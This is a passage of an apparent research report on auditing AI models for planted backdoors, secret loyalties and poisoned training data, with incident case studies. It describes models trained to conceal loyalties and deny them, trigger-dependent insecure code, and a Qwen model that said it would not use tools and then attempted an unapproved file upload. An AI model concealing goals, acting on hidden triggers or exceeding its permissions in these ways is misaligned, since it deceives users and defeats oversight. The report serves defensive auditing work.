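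Audit results can be unstable even with a stronger investigator. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as investigators, to measure how often other models cheated on impossible coding tasks. In one pairing of investigator and target, giving the investigator a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average cheating score from 4.8 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale. In another, giving it records of the target's earlier test results raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that increase also appeared when the investigator received only a short description of the earlier test. Auditors who report such a score should therefore also report the exact instructions and material the investigator had.

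The most successful blind audit so far involved much simpler models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 pieces of information. They made 24 altered copies, each with one flaw, such as underestimating the risk for a certain group of patients. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times. It could only request predictions, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws. It found the same 23 of the 24 flaws each time.

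It also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang set in advance. Most of the failures were real but small irregularities, and 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A person would have had to sort through all of these to find the planted flaws.

Liu and Yang wrote a script that found all 24 flaws, but they knew which kinds to look for when they wrote it. The flaws were also common enough to find. For instance, the affected patient groups made up between 6% and 13% of the training patients. An auditor can cover most combinations of 25 clinical measurements fairly well, but not the range of letters that citizens might write to an agency.

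### Searching for a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger tested how much an auditor needs to know to find a narrow secret loyalty. They used their models that encourage extreme acts favouring one politician, in three sizes (1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters), and compared five levels of knowledge:

1. The auditor knows that models can have hidden objectives.
2. The auditor also knows that models can have secret loyalties.
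3. The auditor also knows the condition that activates this loyalty, but not the politician.
4. The auditor knows the politician, but not the condition.
5. The auditor knows both.

At each level, they tried five fixed techniques, including direct questions, prefilling and user-turn sampling, and collected 30 replies per technique from each model. At the first three levels, none of the 1,350 replies revealed the loyalty. Once the auditor knew who the politician was, direct questions to the 7-billion-parameter model worked best, revealing the loyalty in five of 30 replies (17%). Most other combinations of technique and model did worse, and several still revealed nothing.

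Petri did no better at the first three levels. Its scores for the loyal models were about the same as for the original Qwen models, and a manual check confirmed that the loyalty never appeared in its conversations.

The people who wrote the prompts knew the secret and had to ignore it, so this wasn't a true blind audit. If anything, knowing it probably helped them. But each technique used only ten different prompts at each level, and a determined auditor would try many more.

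Even an auditor who knew everything would need a control. At the fifth level, Petri brought out loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the trained models. But the smallest original model, which had no planted loyalty, looked loyal in 70% of its conversations because it tended to go along with extreme prompts. Comparing how loyal a model was to different politicians worked better. When Lamerton and Roger used the five fixed techniques on the 7-billion-parameter model, 18% of replies showed loyalty to the real beneficiary, compared with 4% to 8% for four other politicians.

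An auditor could turn this comparison into a search by testing every plausible beneficiary under every plausible condition:

conversations needed = beneficiaries × conditions × conversations per combination

Testing 200 politicians under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations, so Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search impractical. The agency's problem may be smaller. If it has 30 large contractors and can think of ten situations in which a model might favour one of them, it needs 6,000 conversations at the same 20 per combination, which an automated auditor could run. The search would still fail if the list left out the real condition.

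### Reviewing the training data instead

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger took three training datasets with different shares of poisoned records. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 randomly chosen conversations from each dataset and rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5.

| Share of records poisoned | Given the top rating | Of these, actually poisoned |
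|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Precision seems to have fallen because poisoned records became rarer while the false-alarm rate stayed at about 2%, though the numbers are tiny. In each sample, the reviewer gave the top rating to two clean records. It caught perhaps 40% of the poisoned ones. If those rates held in a dataset with 0.1% poisoned records, the reviewer would flag about 40 poisoned records and 2,000 clean ones in every 100,000, so only about one flagged record in 50 would be poisoned.

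Even so, an auditor who reads a few dozen flagged records and finds one that praises violence on behalf of a politician learns more from it than from all 1,350 replies. A record that only leaves a complaint out of a summary would look far less alarming. Lamerton and Roger also warn that more sophisticated poisoning might escape this kind of review, as Draganov and colleagues found in their tests.

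### The TrojAI programme

The largest set of blind tests comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams submitted detection software, and NIST ran it on test models on computers cut off from the internet. The teams never saw those models, so they couldn't check them for backdoors by hand.

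TrojAI was less blind than the 2025 game because teams received some labelled examples of clean and backdoored models of the same type in each round, although later rounds sometimes provided only one of each. The software also only had to estimate how likely a model was to have a backdoor, not describe it. However, TrojAI tested far more models than any auditing game and included clean ones, so it could measure false alarms.

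False alarms were a problem throughout. Some clean models had learned misleading shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector could mistake these for backdoors. Detectors written for one round of image classifiers also often did much worse when the evaluators ran them on models from other rounds.

In one language-model round, the four best detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly, but the test set had only 12 models, and every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried models with less reliable backdoors, the detectors' results varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, weaker backdoors had barely affected the detectors. The loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's models appear about 70% of the time, so they would have been too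 unreliable to qualify for the original language-model test.

Only 194 of the 19,264 models were in the rounds for large language models, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues regard detection in today's much larger models as unsolved. They found that statistical checks on weights are fast but lose power as models grow, while reconstructing the trigger works better on larger models but takes much more computation. Combining detectors from several teams gave better results than combining detectors from a single team.

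In its later rounds, TrojAI also tested methods for removing backdoors. It scored them with

fidelity = share of the backdoor's success removed × share of general ability kept

In the language model results that Reese and colleagues show, the best repair method scored 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect repair. Replacing a suspect model would be safer for the agency than trying to repair it.

### Whether white-box access helps

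The 2025 game seems to show that auditors need the weights, while AuditBench seems to show that black-box tools work better. The results are easier to reconcile if access to the weights is considered separately from the tools used. An auditor with the weights can still use every black-box tool and ignore any white-box tool that doesn't help. So the AuditBench results are evidence against particular interpretability tools used by a particular investigator, not against giving auditors the weights.

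The best black-box tools, text completion and user-turn sampling, also require control over the raw text that the model receives, which many commercial services don't offer. The agency has this control because it runs the model itself. Someone auditing a closed model might have to negotiate for it.

AuditBench may also have been a hard test for white-box tools. Three of the five tools gave the investigator readings from 50 fixed, general questions, which may contain little trace of a behaviour that appears only when someone discusses a particular law. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, the document-trained models with weaker concealment training. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by almost four points.

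Which audit methods work best seems to depend a great deal on whether a model will put its secret into words. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. Prefilling was among the best methods in every test. White-box tools also helped, but less. *Pando* (2026) varied whether models gave truthful explanations of their decisions, misleading ones or none. When the explanations were truthful, questioning the models worked at least as well as any white-box method. Otherwise, some white-box methods did better, particularly those that measure how strongly each part of the input affects the answer.

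*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical models with planted biases. The more often a model voiced its bias, the easier it was to audit by questioning (a correlation of 0.79). All three white-box tools helped auditors find racial bias, but one of them, steering, made age bias harder to find.

Access to a model's weights sometimes adds almost nothing to an audit. Liu and Yang's auditor described two small clinical networks about as accurately through queries alone as it did when given the weights. But Kane and colleagues' fine-tuning method, which requires the weights, worked on models that prompting had failed to expose.

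The evidence supports Casper and colleagues' case for giving auditors the weights, though the benefit today comes as much from freer sampling and fine-tuning as from reading activations. An auditor with limited time should probably start with large batches of varied prompts, then examine the model's internals if the responses provide a lead or contain nothing useful.

### How well test models represent real cases

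Researchers can be sure what an audit should find only when they test it on a model with a planted behaviour, but such a model may be easier to audit than a real case. They usually plant the behaviour with a short burst of extra training, which can leave clear traces inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour acquired more gradually might be harder to find. Some of the behaviours in their test models, such as flattery, also show up in ordinary replies, so they are not well hidden.

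The test models don't plan ahead either. Prasanna and colleagues point out that no existing test model reliably recognises an audit and changes its behaviour to pass. The models have only learned to deny things, so success against them is little evidence that an audit would work on a more capable model that could tell when it was being tested.

Some audits may fail because the test model shows its planted behaviour only weakly. Kane and colleagues screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen 3 14B, before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven of the 13 passed.

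AuditBench also contains no clean models, and its investigator knows that there is a planted behaviour to find. The benchmark therefore measures how often an investigator can identify a planted behaviour, but not how often it would wrongly report one in a clean model.

How someone plants a real behaviour will also affect the odds of finding it. Someone who wanted a model to drop complaints would most likely train it on examples of summaries that omit them, which is closer to AuditBench's example conversations than to its descriptive documents. Prasanna and colleagues note that models trained on examples rarely describe their own behaviour, even before any concealment training, which suggests that they may be able to report little about it. The 22% average for the hardest group may therefore be a better guide for the agency than the 58% headline figure.

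Suppose the agency thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden behaviour, and that an audit would find it 22% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to

(0.10 × 0.78) / (0.10 × 0.78 + 0.90) ≈ 0.08, or 8%

With a 58% success rate, it would fall to about 4.5%. Repeating the audit would help only if the new attempts tried something different.

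## Surveys and incidents in deployed systems

Reports about AI supply chains often use "backdoor" for deliberate hidden behaviour in a model, malware in a file or package, and accidental changes alike. There is plenty of public evidence of malware and accidental changes, but much less of deliberate hidden behaviour in widely used language models. The clearest cases of such behaviour involve a system prompt, which is far easier to change than weights.

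### Malware scans of model-sharing sites

The security company Protect AI scans public models on Hugging Face. By April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. If each of those models had its own repository, the scanner flagged about 3.7% of repositories.

These totals count warnings, not confirmed attacks. A warning may mean only that a file could run code when someone opens it, which is also true of many harmless files in older formats. JFrog, another security company, counted only models with a working harmful payload. By early 2024 it had found about 100 on Hugging Face, and it suspected that security researchers had made some of them. The two companies scanned at different times and by different methods, so comparing their counts would not give a reliable false-alarm rate, but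 the gap suggests that real attacks are a small share of the warnings.

Neither count covers hidden behaviour in weights, which these scanners don't look for.

### Tests for political bias

Several groups have tested whether Chinese open-weight models answer political questions differently from other models. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

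CAISI also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, that model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These weaknesses are serious, but ordinary security tests reveal them, so they are not hidden behaviours.

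A model's answers can depend heavily on the language of the question. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. An auditor who tested only in English would have missed most of this. Yet *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which covers three Chinese chatbots and over 100 prompts, reports almost identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. The tests used different models and questions. A chatbot service can also filter answers after the model produces them, which may explain part of the disagreement.

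Tests on downloaded weights avoid that complication. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes one test by Interpretic AI, a company that publishes modified models. Another language model classified Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B as censoring its answers to 98 of 113 sensitive questions in Chinese. After Interpretic edited the weights, the count fell to four. Interpretic had an interest in showing a large improvement and did not identify the grading model, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain a change this large.

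Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models and found mixed results that don't support one verdict on all Chinese models. GLM-5.3 Flash, for instance, said directly that China violates human rights. Censorship also doesn't always pass to models trained on a Chinese model's answers. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes an experiment in which the company CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's model denied that there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but the new model described them.

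Government evaluations quickly go out of date. The US think tank CNAS (2026) counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026, but the reports did not all measure the same things. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost but included no results on political content, so an agency considering that model can't assume the 2025 findings still apply.

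Censorship of this kind is only partly hidden. China's rules for public AI services, in force since August 2023, openly forbid content such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. Users can also see a refusal, but a one-sided answer is harder to notice, especially when the question wasn't about China. CEPA, another think tank, cites an Estonian report in which DeepSeek answered a question about atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha by adding that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue."

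### Tests for worse code

A coding model that writes code less carefully for some clients would be a greater concern for auditors, because those clients may never see the code that others receive. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 for this in 2025. In one example from its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the model wrote sound code for processing payments. When the prompt added that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, the model wrote passwords into the program, handled user input unsafely and produced invalid code, but still told the user that the code followed best practice.

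According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek's model on 50 coding tasks with 121 sets of trigger words, running each combination five times for a total of 30,250 tests.

In 2026, Hirundo, which sells evaluations and repairs of open-weight models, asked Qwen3-Coder-30B to write the same web service repeatedly, changing only the sentence that named the client. It then attacked the finished programs with standard tools. In a similar test that year, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 on eight coding tasks (*What's in America's Code?*, 2026).

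| Test | Comparison condition | Condition of concern |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, DeepSeek-R1 | No added context: 19% of outputs vulnerable | Industrial control system in Tibet: 27.2% |
| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder | Chinese defence contractor: 59% of programs exploitable | US defence contractor: 70% |
| Hirundo, same model told to write secure code | Neutral client: 59% exploitable | US defence contractor: 74% |
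| Hirundo, leaks of private data | Neutral client: about a third of programs | Hong Kong pro-democracy group: nearly half |
| Booz Allen, Qwen3-Coder | No named client | US federal agency: vulnerability score 130% higher |

In Booz Allen's test, Kimi K2.5's score did not change when the client was a US federal agency. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, and Claude's fell by 18%.

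CrowdStrike's figures from The Hacker News (2025) show why the number of comparisons matters. Each set of trigger words had 50 × 5 = 250 runs. If the baseline had the same number, and the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between 19% and 27.2% would be

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

The 8.2-point difference is about 2.2 standard errors, which would be fairly convincing if CrowdStrike had tested only Tibet. But among 120 comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two increases at least that large. CrowdStrike also reported similar problems with prompts that mentioned Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and chance is a less likely explanation when several related triggers have the same effect.

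Hirundo's three gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, according to its own statistical tests. But the company chose the task with the clearest gap from a sample of 11, which tends to exaggerate an effect unless researchers measure it again on fresh outputs.

Booz Allen's evidence is weaker than its headline suggests. *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports that the firm scored only 1,016 of 3,389 runs for security flaws, because models refused many requests. That averages seven or eight scored outputs for each combination of the five models and 27 sets of trigger words, before dividing them by task. Refusals can also distort the comparison between clients, since a model may refuse the harder tasks for one client and attempt them for another.

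The appendix is also inconsistent. It reports that the Chinese models refused the China-related version of every paired request and accepted the Russia-related version, but the highest average refusal rate in its chart is 80%. Booz Allen uses the results to argue for banning Chinese models from US government work, but the data are much stronger evidence for testing Qwen3-Coder more closely than for a conclusion about every Chinese model.

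### Why a difference does not show intent

If further tests confirm that a model writes worse code for US government clients, someone may have trained it to do so, but there are at least two other plausible explanations.

Training a model to avoid certain subjects may damage its work when they come up. Booz Allen recorded a case in which the written reasoning of MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, quoted a rule against military assistance and included arguments for and against refusing. The model then wrote unusually poor code. SecurityBrief UK reports that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes planned a complete answer and then refused to give it, even when CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights. Both cases look more like the effect of a clumsy content rule than a deliberate attempt to plant security flaws.

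The model may also have learned to write less secure code for some types of organisation from its training data, if public code for those organisations tends to be older or less secure. One of Hirundo's results is consistent with this. After the company retrained Qwen3-Coder, most of the gaps disappeared, but the model still wrote less secure code for the US defence contractor than for a neutral client. Hirundo thinks the remaining effect depends on the type of organisation rather than the country.

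Hirundo and Booz Allen both say they cannot show intent. To show it, an auditor would need other evidence, such as training records, internal instructions or testimony from people who worked on the model. A very specific trigger would also help, because a long, meaningless phrase that always produces the same harmful command is much harder to explain as an accident than a modest rise in coding errors.

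Auditors can establish whether the behaviour depends on the client without settling who caused it. A useful measure is

conditioned effect = (error rate for the named client − error rate for similar clients) in the suspect model − the same difference in comparison models

The second part removes effects that many models share. According to Lawfare, CrowdStrike itself warned that other models may react to their own trigger words.

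The agency could take 200 letters that contain complaints and make 50 copies of each, identical except that each names a different contractor. If the agency had singled out one contractor as suspicious beforehand, and the model dropped complaints about that contractor more often than about any other, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 50. The agency should then stop using the model for those letters, whether or not anyone caused the problem deliberately.

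### Data: the claim about DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 in 2025. They say Pliny placed text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained on it, and users could then get around the model's safeguards. The only source they cite is a post that Pliny co-wrote.

The claim is possible, since developers train on public code. To establish it, someone would have to show that the text was in DeepSeek's training data, that R1 responded to it in a way that similar models did not, and that the response came from training rather than from text the model read while answering. DeepSeek hasn't published its training data, so outsiders can't directly check whether the text was in it.

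CAISI found that a later, more secure version of R1 answered 94% of malicious requests when tested with a common jailbreaking technique. This further weakens the case for poisoning: a phrase that gets around R1's safeguards is not much evidence of it, because many other phrases would probably have worked too.

This alleged backdoor has no meaningful detection time, because the person who says they planted it announced it and nobody is known to have discovered it independently. DeepSeek could have searched its data for the text and traced it to a repository, and a filter for instructions aimed at AI models might have removed the text before training. An outside auditor could compare R1's response to the claimed trigger with its responses to many similar phrases, and run the same test on models trained before the text appeared.

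### Weights: an upload attempt by Qwen

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported an incident with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which it had asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote that it would not use any tools, but then examined the computer it was running on and tried to send a short test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

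The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) reports that Cohere considered two explanations for the attempted upload, a habit left over from training or a deliberate mechanism for contacting Alibaba. Cohere said that nobody outside the lab that trained the model could tell which was right. Other researchers thought an accident was more likely. As The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* explains, Alibaba probably trained the model in thousands of practice environments. If many of these stored files on the company's own servers, the model could have learned to save files there.

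Cohere also gave the model the beginning of a network command and found that it sometimes filled in Alibaba addresses. Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour. The objection doesn't apply to the original attempt, which happened without a partial command, but that attempt involved a harmless test file, not stolen data. Cohere sells competing models to governments, so it had a commercial interest in the story, but it published its raw records so that others could check them.

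Network isolation blocked and revealed the attempt. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that it happened in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, so ordinary testing would probably have missed it. At that rate, an auditor would need to test at least 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while a service that runs 10 million actions a week could see up to 100 attempts in that time. Organisations that run agents can avoid relying on chance detection by blocking all outgoing connections except those on an approved list and recording every blocked attempt.

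### Software: the LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a software library that lets programs use models from many AI companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. They had compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its release process, and used credentials exposed through it to publish under LiteLLM's name.

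The malicious versions of LiteLLM collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to an outside server. This was ordinary malware, but because LiteLLM sits between an application and its model, the attackers could also have altered prompts or answers. The published analyses describe theft and attempts to spread to other machines, and do not report altered answers.

The discovery owed a lot to luck. An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, noticed a problem when a machine crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a mistake in the malware made it start copies of itself until the computer ran out of resources. The engineer had not chosen to install LiteLLM, which another tool had brought in automatically.

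PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the first user report at 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and the removal at 2 hours 32 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives only about 40 minutes in total. PyPI runs the site and published a detailed timeline, so its figure is probably more accurate.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions during that time. In August 2026 the security company Corgea (2026) relayed an estimate that the attack had exposed about 434,000 automated build pipelines at more than 2,500 organisations. The pipeline estimate is several times larger than the download count, so the two must measure different things, and neither counts the organisations that lost secrets.

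Several ordinary checks would have worked faster than waiting for a crash:

- **Compare the package with its source.** LiteLLM's public code repository had no release matching the malicious versions. A program could have noticed this within minutes of the upload.
- **Use a lock file with hashes.** This makes the installer accept only the exact files that someone approved earlier. LiteLLM's official container image fixed its package versions in advance and was unaffected.
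- **Wait before installing new releases.** A three-day delay would have protected every user who applied it, because PyPI removed the packages in under three hours. Urgent security fixes need an exception to the delay.

PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. Users who pin a version still have to check the one they approved.

### Inference code: the Claude serving faults

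In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Nobody had attacked the system, and the weights had not changed. According to the account Anthropic published that September, the first fault began on 5 August, when its software started sending some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, reaching 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour on 31 August.

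Anthropic introduced two more faults on 25 August. A configuration error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a few users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters. A separate code change exposed a hidden compiler fault that could remove the most probable token from the list of choices.

Users noticed first and complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing these complaints from normal variation. It corrected the configuration error on 2 September and the routing error on 4 September, though the routing fix took about two more weeks to reach every platform. The earliest fault went uncorrected for roughly a month.

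Anthropic gave several reasons why its evaluations had missed the problem. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can still succeed after one bad token. The faults also affected different hardware in different ways, which made the reports look contradictory. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen errors.

A better check would have compared individual tokens from the live service with those from a trusted copy of the model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a method and showed that it could detect simulated serving faults. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a random sample of about 375 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. Anthropic could have run that many comparisons every day on every type of hardware.

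Third-party companies that serve open-weight models have similar problems. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests by Moonshot in which some companies' versions of its Kimi K2 model matched the reference version's pattern of tool use only 61% to 72% of the time. A customer who sees such a difference can't tell from the outputs alone whether the company made a mistake, used a smaller version to save money, or altered the model on purpose.

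### System prompts: the Grok cases

The public cases that come closest to a secret loyalty involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users asked Grok for its instructions and found one to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the instruction without approval and that the company had removed it.

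The instruction to Grok was deliberate and undisclosed, and it favoured particular people under a particular condition. But it was in plain English, and Grok repeated it when asked. Users would have been much less likely to find it if someone had trained the same preference into the weights and taught the model to deny it. It is not public how long the instruction was in place before users saw it.

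On 14 May 2025, Grok began talking about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. Users noticed within hours because the replies made no sense. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, require review of every change and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

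Another failure followed in July, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update to the code that supplied the chatbot's instructions, which it said was active for 16 hours. The update brought back old instructions that made Grok imitate the tone of users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI said this was an accident, although people had written the instructions.

xAI could probably have caught the February and May changes fastest by comparing a hash of the live prompt with the approved version's hash every minute and raising an alarm at any difference. The check has to cover the complete text that reaches the model, because code elsewhere in the system can add to the prompt. This comparison wouldn't have stopped the July failure if the company had approved the update, so xAI also needed to test the new instructions on hostile posts before release.

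Publishing the prompt lets outsiders read it, but they still have to trust that the published version is the one in use. The provenance record should show who changed the prompt, when, and who approved it. In May, xAI knew the time of the change to within minutes but never publicly named the person responsible.

### Hardware: China's questions to NVIDIA

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had said that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked NVIDIA to submit supporting documents.

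NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips also had no kill switches or spyware, and argued that building them in would create a weakness hackers could exploit.

Neither side published evidence that could settle the matter. The regulator didn't identify a suspicious circuit, firmware version or network connection, and NVIDIA didn't release its full chip design or an independent review of the H20. According to the public record, nobody had found a backdoor, so the case has no detection time. The case is evidence of a political dispute, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the H20 contains a hidden function.

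Attestation could not have settled the dispute, but China could have monitored the chips' network traffic. With NVIDIA's cooperation, it could also have had independent reviewers read the firmware, and taken apart a sample chip to compare its circuits with the design. Even together, these checks could miss a function that waits for a rare signal, so NVIDIA has no practical way to fully prove its denial.

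### Why known cases do not give a rate

The incidents came to light because something went visibly wrong or because someone announced it. Malware crashed a computer, Claude wrote Thai characters, and Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations. Someone who conceals a behaviour successfully leaves no such sign. The number of known cases depends on more than how many there are:

known cases = actual cases × chance of discovery × chance of disclosure

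The number of publicly known cases does not, on its own, show how many deployed systems have a planted behaviour. If 100 systems had one, and investigators discovered 4% of them and made half of their discoveries public, the public would know of two cases. The public would also know of two if only four systems had a planted behaviour and investigators discovered all four, but again made only half public.

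Companies may be unlikely to disclose incidents publicly. Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and that the United States has no comprehensive federal rule guaranteeing public disclosure. Companies also have commercial reasons to stay quiet, while competitors and security firms have reasons to publicise weak evidence.

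US officials fear that Chinese models contain data-stealing backdoors, but Semafor reports that there is no solid evidence of this. Such backdoors are therefore not a known fact, though the lack of evidence is a poor reason to conclude that they don't exist, because few of the published tests could have found one.

A survey could put a limit on the rate if it chose models at random and used an audit method with a known chance of success. If *n* audits find nothing, each would detect a planted behaviour with probability *s*, and there are no false alarms, the 95% upper limit on the share of affected models is about

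3 / (n × s)

With 1,000 models and the 22% success rate from AuditBench's hardest group, the limit would be about 1.4%. Hugging Face hosts well over a million models, so more than 10,000 could still be affected. The malware scans covered enough models for such an estimate but didn't test their behaviour. The political tests examined behaviour in only a few well-known models.

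## Trials of methods that verify what was run

An audit covers only the model that the auditor examined. When the agency's caseworkers use their assistant, they rely on three further claims: that the developer trained the weights on the data it declared, that the volunteer's 4-bit file came from those weights, and that the rented server ran that file. Researchers have tested ways to check each claim.

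### From declared data to weights

A developer that declares its training data could leave poisoned records off the list. A verifier could check the list by repeating the whole training run and comparing the weights. However, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

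Shavit had proposed repeating only part of the run a few months earlier, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The idea builds on proof of learning, a 2021 method for showing who trained a model. It works like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and of the running averages that the training method uses. It also records the settings, the random seed and the data in the order the model saw it.
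2. The developer gives the verifier hashes of these records, so that it can't change them later.
3. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, loads the first of each pair and repeats the training on the recorded data.
4. The verifier compares the result with the second checkpoint.

If the data is confidential, the verifier can do this on an isolated set of machines that both sides trust.

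Even an honest replay rarely gives exactly the same weights, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. Choi and colleagues therefore measure the error as

distance between replayed and saved weights / average distance the weights moved in that segment

A strict limit on this error will flag some honest runs, while a loose one leaves room to hide changes.

A dishonest developer might also invent training records that end at the right weights. For example, it could claim that training started from "random" weights that were in fact close to the finished ones. To prevent this, the developer has to generate the starting weights from a short agreed seed and commit to the order of the data before training begins. An agreed seed also limits the tampering with random numbers that Goldwasser and colleagues warned about.

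Choi and colleagues added a test cheap enough to run on every segment. A model usually predicts text slightly better just after training on it, so for each record *d* they calculate

memorisation(*d*) = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. This value should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d*, and it did so on average in GPT-2 and in Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The whole set of checks added as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. However, Choi and colleagues say that any check much cheaper than full retraining will almost certainly miss a change of only a few records. That is a serious gap, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor.

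### Exact replay and signed training records

If an honest replay matches exactly, the verifier doesn't have to tolerate any error, and even one undeclared document will show up. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters at the company Gensyn and made the training exactly repeatable by fixing the order of every addition, the order of the data and the way the GPUs combined their results. An auditor can repeat a training step on a single consumer graphics card, or even an ordinary processor, and get the same bits as the original cluster of 48 GPUs.

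Training cost about five times as much as it would have with standard optimised software. Partly because of this, the team used about a tenth as much data as the developers of a comparable open model, and OPEN-1B scores worse on benchmarks. The replay also relies on Gensyn's proprietary maths library, which auditors have to trust, much as Thompson's victim had to trust the compiler.

Checkpoints also take up storage. Donaghy and colleagues saved one every 100 steps. To check a step between two checkpoints, an auditor has to start at the earlier one and replay everything up to that step, as in the scheme that *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes. With a checkpoint every *g* steps, checking a randomly chosen step requires replaying (*g* + 1)/2 steps on average, or about 50 here.

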